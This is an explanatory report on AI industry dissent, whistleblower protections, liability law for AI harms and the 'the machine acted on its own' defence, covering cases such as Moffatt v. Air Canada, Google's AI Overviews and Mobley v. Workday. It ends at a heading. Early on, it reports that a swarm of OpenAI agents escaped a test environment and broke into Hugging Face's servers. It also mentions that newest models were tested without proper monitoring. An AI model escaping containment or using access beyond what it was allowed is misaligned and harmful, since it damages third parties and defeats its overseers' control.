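Employees of AI companies tried several forms of dissent in 2026. One was an open letter in which nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers not to loosen limits on military use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not allow its technology to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

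"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, was a gentler letter. It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building advanced models. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that there were more than 1,200 by the next day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that it hoped to contribute to the work.

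Signing the letter took little courage because the boss signed it too, and it disclosed no secrets. But it was useful to the public, because when companies tell lawmakers they can manage the risks, lawmakers can now point out that hundreds of the companies' own staff, including 394 at OpenAI, want the means to slow down.

Jacob Coxon went further on 8 September by resigning from Anthropic. Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls Coxon a whistleblower and reports that the resignation came two months before any of Coxon's shares in the company would have vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that Coxon was sincere,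 though not that the criticism was right. By the definitions above, Coxon was mainly a conscientious refuser who explained the refusal in public, because the post judged the companies' conduct rather than revealing hidden facts.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the researcher's warning, and Amodei soon afterwards spoke to the UN Security Council about the danger. The company and its critic seem to agree that the race is dangerous, but they disagree about whether a responsible company can take part in it.

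The dispute at OpenAI was more bitter. In July the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

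OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not said publicly what each of them did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at another safety organisation.

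The researchers' account is much more detailed. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, maintain that they stayed within their jobs and the working norms of the time:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and says the company was still writing the relevant policies as the investigation went on.
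- Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems easy to monitor, with the knowledge of senior people at OpenAI, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, which IT failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

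They also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's research to the press, and fear that colleagues will now keep quiet because nobody knows what is allowed.

Both sides could be partly right. Sharing material with outsiders might break a written policy even if everyone had done it for years, and disappearing messages destroy records that a later inquiry might need. But a company that dismisses the people who deal with its outside investigators should expect suspicion. It could reduce that suspicion by showing the evidence to someone independent, in confidence if necessary.

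Constantin reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal. Because their party was in the minority, they could not compel OpenAI to answer. Their letter also mentions two other employees who, months before the Hugging Face breach, warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter about its security. Congress learned of them from The New York Times.

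### Leaving or staying

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, urged researchers who care about safety to quit. Bengio, whose work helped create modern AI, admits that he played down its dangers for years so he could keep doing work he loved, and he suspects that others are doing the same. He thinks safety teams do not slow the AI race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's aim of shipping the next model. He also quotes Coxon, who describes colleagues who have accepted that the race will happen and so "put their head down" and make their own part as safe as they can.

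Bengio has an interest in the answer because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI and is hiring. He discloses this and also concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

That concession begins a strong case for staying. OpenAI's executives could ignore the two employees who warned them, but nobody outside the company could have given that warning. Korbak and colleagues argue that safety staff see risks before anyone else, and even after their dismissal they urged former colleagues to stay and keep holding OpenAI to its mission. If the most careful people leave, the company may also replace them with less careful ones.

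The philosopher Bernard Williams examined the replacement argument in 1973 with the story of George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and work faster. Williams thought it far from obvious that George must accept, because a person's deepest commitments are not just one more factor in calculating the best result. Someone who stays in a job to slow the work down ought to be able to name something they have slowed. Otherwise, Arendt's warning about choosing the lesser evil applies to them.

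The history of the atomic bomb offers little encouragement either to people who resign or to those who stay and object. Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project in 1944, when it became clear that Germany would not have an atomic bomb, and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. His departure did not stop the bomb, and the public heard nothing of it at the time because the work was secret. Leo Szilard stayed, and in July 1945 he gathered about seventy colleagues' signatures on a petition against using the bomb on Japan without warning. The petition did not reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

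Coxon's resignation reached a much larger audience, with over 115 million views within about a day. But only a few people can draw that much attention by resigning, and each can do it only once. Joe Benton chose something in between. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes leaving the company for METR, which examines AI companies from outside. Benton can still use the same expertise there without being paid by a company competing to develop AI, though METR sees only what companies agree to show it, unless a law gives it more access.

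Perhaps the best advice depends on the job. Someone in pretraining who shared Coxon's view would need a very good reason to stay, because their work makes the models stronger. An incident investigator can do more good inside the company, as long as managers listen and the company lets outsiders check the results.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of companies that develop the most advanced models when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

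The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who stumbles on a danger is not covered. The report must concern a breach of the law itself or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The two employees who complained about monitoring at OpenAI told the right people, but they might have struggled to show that the danger was that large. METR, other safety organisations and journalists are not on the list of recipients. Even if Korbak had blown the whistle to METR, and he does not claim he did, this law would not obviously have protected him.

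The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It also protects people who go to the press, but normally only if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report, or if there is an imminent danger to the public or a risk of retaliation. It may be of little help to an employee in San Francisco, where many of the relevant people work.

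The AI Act's rules on human oversight of benefit systems do not apply until December 2027, so a European office that gives a caseworker no time to read files is not yet breaking them. She could still report a breach of data protection law, which the directive also covers.

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter in June 2024 that most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect reports that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, whether or not it has broken a law. The bill would also cover contractors and prevent companies from using employment contracts to make people sign the protection away.

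These measures mostly protect people who report, so someone who only refuses has less protection. California law forbids employers from punishing workers for refusing to do something illegal, but a company can generally dismiss an engineer who refuses a lawful task because she thinks it is dangerous. She may therefore be safer if she also reports the danger, provided she puts both the refusal and the report in writing and sends the report to a legally recognised recipient.

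## Liability rules: who pays when an AI system does harm

Employees who refuse or speak up will not prevent every accident, and injured people will want compensation as well as an explanation. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to read prescriptions and label boxes of pills. The agent misreads 2.5 milligrams of a blood thinner as 25. A pharmacist with a long queue hands over the box without checking it, and the patient spends three weeks in hospital with internal bleeding. She could sue the pharmacist, the chain, the developer of the agent or the firm that supplied its language model. What she has to prove depends on the kind of liability she relies on.

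### Four kinds of claim

| Kind of liability | Who pays | What the teacher must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | The defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and this caused a foreseeable kind of harm |
| Vicarious liability | An employer | An employee wronged her in the course of their work |
| Product liability | The manufacturer | The product was defective, and the defect caused her injury |
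| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | Whoever carries on the activity | The activity caused the kind of harm that makes it dangerous |

Negligence law works well for a claim against the pharmacist, who had a duty to check the label and didn't. A claim against the developer is harder, because the teacher would have to show what a careful developer would have done, and the developer holds the records of its tests.

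Vicarious liability makes the chain pay instead of the pharmacist, since the chain can better afford it, even if it trained its staff well. But it applies only if an employee did something wrong. If the agent had dispensed the pills by itself, it might be that no employee was careless, and courts do not treat software as an employee. The teacher would then have to argue that the chain was negligent in letting the agent work alone.

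Product liability requires a defect, but the manufacturer need not have been careless. American courts treat manufacturing mistakes, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings as defects. Many of them expect a claimant who alleges an unsafe design to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which makes the claim resemble negligence. American courts are also unsure whether an AI model is a product, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

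Strict liability for dangerous activities requires neither carelessness nor a defect. If a demolition firm's explosives break a neighbour's windows, the firm pays even if it worked carefully. Courts apply this rule to only a few activities, and using software to label pills is unlikely to become one of them.

### What each rule makes a developer do

Liability also affects what developers do before an accident. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a company was careless to leave a barge with nobody aboard. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under the Hand formula, skipping a precaution is negligent if

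B < P × L.

Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $2 million and remove a 1% chance of $150 million in harm. The expected harm is $1.5 million (1% of $150 million), which is less than the precaution costs. Skipping it is therefore not negligent, and if the accident happens, the victims bear the whole loss. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay them $150 million even though its decision was reasonable.

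Under strict liability, this developer still would not buy the precaution, because it costs $2 million and the expected damages are only $1.5 million. But the developer might not sell the system at all. If the system would earn $1 million, a developer liable only for negligence would sell it and keep the full amount, while a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $500,000. Strict liability would also give the developer a reason to look for cheaper precautions that no court would have thought of.

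Strict liability also makes it less important for a court to get the numbers right. If the chance of an accident were really 2%, the expected harm would be $3 million and skipping the precaution would be negligent. But the victims would have to prove that the chance was that high, perhaps using test results that only the developer has. Under strict liability, the developer has a reason to act on its own best estimate, because it pays for the accident whatever the court thinks the odds were.

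### When the developer cannot pay

This assumes the developer can pay for the harm. Suppose it has only $50 million in assets. An accident would bankrupt it, and the victims would recover at most a third of their losses. The developer's own expected cost is now 0.01 × $50 million, or $500,000, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk.

If the risk could be removed for $1 million, a richer developer would pay for it, because that is less than $1.5 million, but this one would not. Neither negligence nor strict liability solves the problem, because a company cannot lose more than it has. A large company can create the problem deliberately by putting a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets.

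One answer is to require the developer to carry $150 million of insurance in order to operate. An insurer would charge at least $1.5 million to cover the risk, but very little if the developer removed the risk by taking the $1 million precaution. Taking the precaution would therefore save the developer at least $500,000. The insurance would also ensure that victims received their compensation.

For this to work, the insurer must be able to estimate the risk and check that the developer took the precaution. Insurers have little experience of AI accidents, and no insurer can cover an unlimited loss. Since 1957 the United States has made operators of nuclear power stations carry insurance, but in the same law Congress limited what the industry would owe after an accident. A similar limit for AI would leave developers with no financial reason to prevent harm above it.

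Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes a different approach to disasters too large to insure. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident shows that the developer was also risking a catastrophe.

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm. It could not pay the last $95 billion, so its expected liability falls short of the expected harm by $95 billion ÷ 10,000, or $9.5 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1% chance of causing a $20 million accident. After such an accident, a court could add $9.5 million ÷ 0.01, or $950 million, in punitive damages. The threat of that award would make the developer's expected liability equal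 the expected harm.

The arithmetic works, but American courts would have trouble using it. They generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would drop. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they are ten or more times the compensation, and this award would be more than 47 times the compensation. A judge or jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. The $50 million company could not pay punitive damages, so Weil also recommends compulsory insurance.

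### The EU's new product liability law

The EU has replaced its 1985 law on defective products with the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). According to the law firm Reed Smith, member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after 8 December that year. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, but an older product counts as new once an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially changes it.

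The directive settles the question that troubles American courts by defining software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Information doesn't count as a product, so a reader who follows bad advice in an e-book has no claim under the directive. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds free software into its own product is liable for defects in that software.

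If the teacher lives in the EU and the chain bought its agent in 2027, she can claim from several companies as "manufacturers". These include the developer and, if the language model was the defective part, the firm that supplied it. Each owes her the full amount. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises. So does a company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it, or develops one for its own use. The pharmacy chain did none of these things, so she would have to sue it for negligence.

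If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are liable too. A distributor becomes liable if the teacher asks it to identify one of these companies, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. These rules may help her less when a business rents software directly from a foreign company, because there may be no importer or distributor. She would then depend on the company having appointed a representative.

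### Proving the defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product acceptable just by warning about it. This rule would matter to a developer that, like the one in the original welfare case, sent a notice about common surnames but left the fault in place. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The victim could then receive compensation even if, as Matthias argued, nobody is to blame for the behaviour.

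The teacher must still prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but she gets help:

- **Evidence.** If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who reads the documents, and can require the developer to present technical material in an understandable form.
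- **Presumption of a defect.** The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.
- **Presumption of a link.** Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if injuries of that kind are typical of it.
- **Complex cases.** If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works.

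The developer can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also avoid paying by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. Member states may restrict this defence.

The defence would probably not help the pharmacy agent's developer, because people have long known that software misreads numbers. But it could succeed if no test could have revealed the error, which is the case that most troubles philosophers. In countries that keep the defence, victims of such an error may therefore get nothing from the manufacturer, although the EU describes the system as liability without fault. The system is stricter than negligence but less strict than the rule for explosives.

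In other respects the directive gives developers few ways to avoid liability. They cannot exclude it by contract, and governments cannot cap it. A developer that still controls its software cannot avoid liability by arguing that a faulty update came after the sale. If a hacker exploits a weakness that made the product defective, the developer still owes the victim the full amount. However, the directive does not require developers to buy insurance. If a liable company goes bankrupt, member states may set up a fund for its victims, but they don't have to.

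### The losses it leaves out

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property, except property used only for work. It also covers the destruction of private data, such as family photographs. It does not cover privacy violations, discrimination or purely financial loss. ActuIA points out that someone whose AI agent loses their money cannot claim compensation under it. JPMorgan Chase, an American bank, said in October that customers who give an agent their passwords will bear such losses themselves.

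The mother in the welfare case has the same problem. Her family lost income, but nobody was injured and nothing was broken. Unless the episode made someone ill, she has no claim under the directive. Many of the harms that people worry about most, such as unfair credit refusals and biased hiring, also fall outside it. Other EU or national law may still provide compensation, but claimants would not have the directive's help in proving their case.

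### Late national laws

Many governments are not ready. Baird (2026) reported in September that three member states had finished writing the directive into national law and another twelve had drafts. From 9 December, Germany's new law covers apps, AI systems and lost data, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria's government finished consulting on its draft on 12 November, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that it had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

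The delay matters because a victim normally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until her country has adopted it. Austrian judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. An injured Austrian who lost money because of the delay might have to sue the state.

### The directive the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law that could have helped the mother, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made negligence and other fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have applied to deployers as well as developers, and to any loss that national law recognises.

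A court could have ordered the office or the developer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the mother showed that the office had broken a relevant duty, for example by ignoring the developer's instructions, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the system's wrong recommendation. She would still have had to show that the recommendation caused her loss. The proposal was much weaker than strict liability, because an office that had done everything properly would have owed her nothing.

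The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make the economy more competitive. The argument resumed in a debate on 22 October 2026, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation.

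The disagreement only partly follows party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, also sees gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has repeatedly said the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

Van Sparrentak has identified a gap in liability law. The Product Liability Directive applies only to products that companies have put on the market or into service, so a developer whose experimental agent escapes from a test could argue that it has supplied no product. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a business whose computers the agent damaged could not use it anyway. The AI Act does not fill this gap. It lets regulators fine a company, but the fine goes into public funds, and the victim still needs a legal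 basis for suing.

### Three American proposals

In the United States, who pays for accidents is mostly a matter of state law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, want to add a federal right to sue for harm done by AI systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of their bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines an AI system so broadly that even software as simple as Robodebt's averaging rule might count.

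Victims could sue a developer for careless design, careless failure to warn, or breaking an express promise about the product, or because the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the last claim is one of strict liability, so the developer could not defend itself by showing that it had taken care.

Deployers would be liable as developers are if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. They would also be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from the developer. This is another response to the problem of the $50 million company, because victims could claim from the deployer, and deployers would have a reason to check that their suppliers were sound. But a small pharmacy could hardly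 pay for a bankrupt developer's error either.

The act would apply to lawsuits filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. That might compensate more people, but it could not change how careful developers were before the act passed. Bexis (2025), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend manufacturers, objects that the bill's findings rely on accusations against chatbot companies that no court had yet upheld.

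The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is at an earlier stage. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by AI agents, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. That would help people like the teacher, who never agreed to deal with an agent and had no contract with its developer.

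In July the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, published *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill that legislators can adopt. It compares building the most advanced AI to blasting, and would not require victims to prove carelessness or a defect. It argues that they cannot prove what is "locked inside" a few companies' laboratories.

The bill would apply only if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage, in one event or over twelve months. It would cover only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. Deployers, users, universities and ordinary software companies would be exempt. A company that publishes its model's weights (the numbers learned in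 training) for others to download would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.

| Proposal | Must the victim prove carelessness or a defect? | Would it cover $150 million of property damage, with no other harm? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Usually one of them, though a broken promise about the product is enough | Yes, if the victim proved one of these grounds |
| CLAIM Act draft | Not carelessness | Potentially, if an AI agent caused it |
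| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Neither | No, because the damage is below $1 billion |

The institute's high threshold makes strict liability easier to defend because it exempts small companies and ordinary accidents. But a developer could also escape strict liability for an accident that killed 99 people. The institute's second model bill, on product liability, is meant for claims about defective models. The first bill also faces the problem of the $50 million company, because few developers could pay for a catastrophe and the institute's summary of the bill does not mention compulsory insurance. However, several developers in the same supply chain would each owe the full amount, which makes it more likely that one of them could pay.

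### Lawsuits or rules

The Trump administration thinks existing liability law works better than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's former head of AI policy, agrees.

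In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell made a good argument that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, because it leaves them to choose the best precautions. AI developers usually know more. A rule about training methods might be obsolete by the time it took effect, while a developer that expects to pay for accidents can change its precautions within a week. In a summary that the Senate Judiciary Committee published, the sponsors of the AI LEAD Act also argue that the bill would encourage safe design without prescribing steps.

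Shavell also described when liability works badly, and much of this applies to AI. Companies have too little reason to prevent harm if they could not pay for it, or if victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because each loses only a little or cannot tell what caused the loss. The families who lost money in the welfare office example might each have had a claim too small to interest a lawyer. Courts can also award damages only after the harm, which does not help if the harm kills the people who would have sued.

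The administration's position also assumes that existing law makes creators liable, which is doubtful. Stanciuc reports that Weil told Bloomberg AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Lawyers disagree about whether the developer or the business that used the agent should pay. New liability laws could settle this, but passing them would mean giving up the claim that existing law is enough.

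Some in Congress want both lawsuits and rules. Hawley's call for new AI regulations put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Victims would then need to know whether the override covered the state liability rules that most of them rely on.

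Rules and lawsuits can also strengthen each other. European courts presume that a product is defective if it breaches certain mandatory safety rules. The AI Act contains many rules of this kind, including a requirement that high-risk systems automatically record what they do. But the EU has postponed these requirements, so claimants cannot yet rely on a breach of them. The delay weakens the existing liability rules, which is a problem for those who oppose new ones on the grounds that the AI Act is enough.

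### Deterring useful work

Critics of strict liability say that it discourages people from making useful things. In the earlier example, strict liability stopped the launch of a system that would earn its developer $1 million but had an expected harm of $1.5 million. Stopping the launch would be a mistake if the system would also save patients and hospitals $3 million that the developer could not charge them for, because society would then be $2.5 million better off with it.

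Vaccines raise the same problem. Since the 1980s the United States has paid people injured by common vaccines from a fund financed by a tax on each dose, so that manufacturers keep making the vaccines. A fund for AI accidents could work similarly, but it would give developers less reason to be careful unless safer developers paid less into it.

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a different solution in 2025. Her bill would protect developers from lawsuits over AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, as long as the developers disclosed information about their systems and did not act recklessly. Some of the burden would fall on people like the pharmacist, who cannot correct a fault in the model. The objection is a better reason for limiting strict liability to the most dangerous systems than for giving developers immunity.

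### Paying instead of answering

Others fear that strict liability would let rich developers buy their way out of blame by treating compensation as a cost of doing business. An experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 shows how a payment can change people's sense of obligation. When some Israeli nurseries began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. They seemed to think they were now paying for the extra time. Lateness stayed high even after the nurseries abolished the fine.

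But the fine was small, and a developer facing a $150 million bill will probably be less relaxed. The risk is greater for harms that each cost little, such as a wrong label that the patient notices before taking a pill. A company might find it cheaper to pay for hundreds of these than to correct the system.

Even after a company has compensated its victims, a regulator can investigate it, and a prosecutor can charge a manager who hid a known danger. Lawsuits can also uncover evidence, especially where the court can order disclosure.

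The EU requires member states to publish final judgments in product liability cases that reach an appeal court. That should help other victims notice a pattern. The tribunal decisions on Robodebt gave no such help because they were unpublished. But most injury claims are settled, often confidentially. If the developer offers the teacher a fair sum on condition that she keeps quiet, she will probably accept it, and the next patient will not know that the agent makes errors with decimal points.

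## The claim that the machine acted on its own, and legal personhood for AI

A company facing a claim over its software can argue that the system acted on its own, without instructions from anyone at the company. Courts have mostly rejected this argument in ordinary civil cases. It is harder to answer when the law requires intent, as hacking laws do. Some lawyers and politicians have proposed accepting the argument by making the machine a legal person that can own money and pay for the harm itself.

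### A chatbot's promise of a refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the discount. Air Canada refused because its policy ruled out claims after travel. The chatbot had linked to a page that explained this policy.

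In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the website against another.

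The phrase "a separate legal entity" is Rivers's own summary of Air Canada's argument about the chatbot. People often attribute it to the airline, as the security writer Bruce Schneier does in *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). The airline's actual argument was stranger, since it would have covered human staff too, and the airline never explained it.

The decision is also narrower than its fame suggests. Rivers applied the ordinary rule on careless misstatements, under which a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Air Canada gave him no information about the kind of chatbot it used. A company that could prove months of careful testing might win a similar case, even though its customer would have lost money. Small-claims decisions also do not bind other courts. Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have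 been much simpler than today's.

### Google's own words

German judges have since considered a system whose answers nobody wrote in advance. When someone searched for a certain publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", Google's AI Overview, a summary shown with the search results, answered yes and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. It had confused the publisher with unrelated firms, much as the welfare system confused two women with the same name. The article it cited first did not mention the publisher.

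On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims. German courts had long held search engines liable for other people's pages only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to extend this rule to overviews. They reasoned that an overview is a newly worded answer, produced by algorithms that only Google controls, and that this one contained claims found on none of the linked pages. They also found that the rule would have given the publisher too little protection. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims, and Google would have had to act only on obvious violations.

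Google replied that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher is liable for a false statement that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside gives the truth. They added that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

The judges did not decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had already complained by email and through Google's online form. The ruling therefore does not settle whether Google is liable for a falsehood it does not know about. This gap matters because of Google's scale. Schneier estimates that an error rate of 10% would produce 16,000 wrong summaries a second. He assumes that every search produces an overview, so the true figure must be lower, but no staff could review even a small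 fraction of that number.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the judges also gave the overview's opinions less free-speech protection because they came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. So Google has to answer for the statement as its own, although no one at Google believed it.

The order is preliminary. It awards no damages, but Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. Google says it will appeal, according to Security Management. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) finds similar reasoning in decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to consider the question on appeal from Hamm. The Frankfurt claimant lost, however, because the overview was not false.

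### The employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday for discrimination, and Workday answered that it sells software and is not an employer.

American anti-discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be such an agent if employers had handed it the job of rejecting applicants. The agent here is the company, not its software. Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating work to software from delegating it to a person. Such a distinction would let an outside recruiter escape the law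 by writing a program that made the same decisions.

Lin tested Workday's argument by imagining a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects every applicant who went to a historically Black college, without telling the employers that it does so. The employers would not be guilty of intentional discrimination, because they would not know. If the law did not cover the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable. Lin wrote that the rule about agents exists to close this gap.

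The judge decided only that Mobley's allegations were good enough for the case to go on. She dismissed his claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let him argue that its tools put some groups at a disadvantage, which can be unlawful whatever the intention. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that this law makes a vendor directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

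Workday's defence now rests mainly on how many parties were involved. In a filing of 10 November, it called itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Two companies built the three tools that the applicants complain about, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday has also asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who joined the age discrimination claim. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). If Workday wins, each member of the group would have to sue alone, and few people would do that over a job they might not have got anyway.

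Workday is blaming its customers, not its software. In Connecticut, those customers cannot blame the software either, because a law in force since October 2026 forbids employers to use AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### California's ban on the excuse

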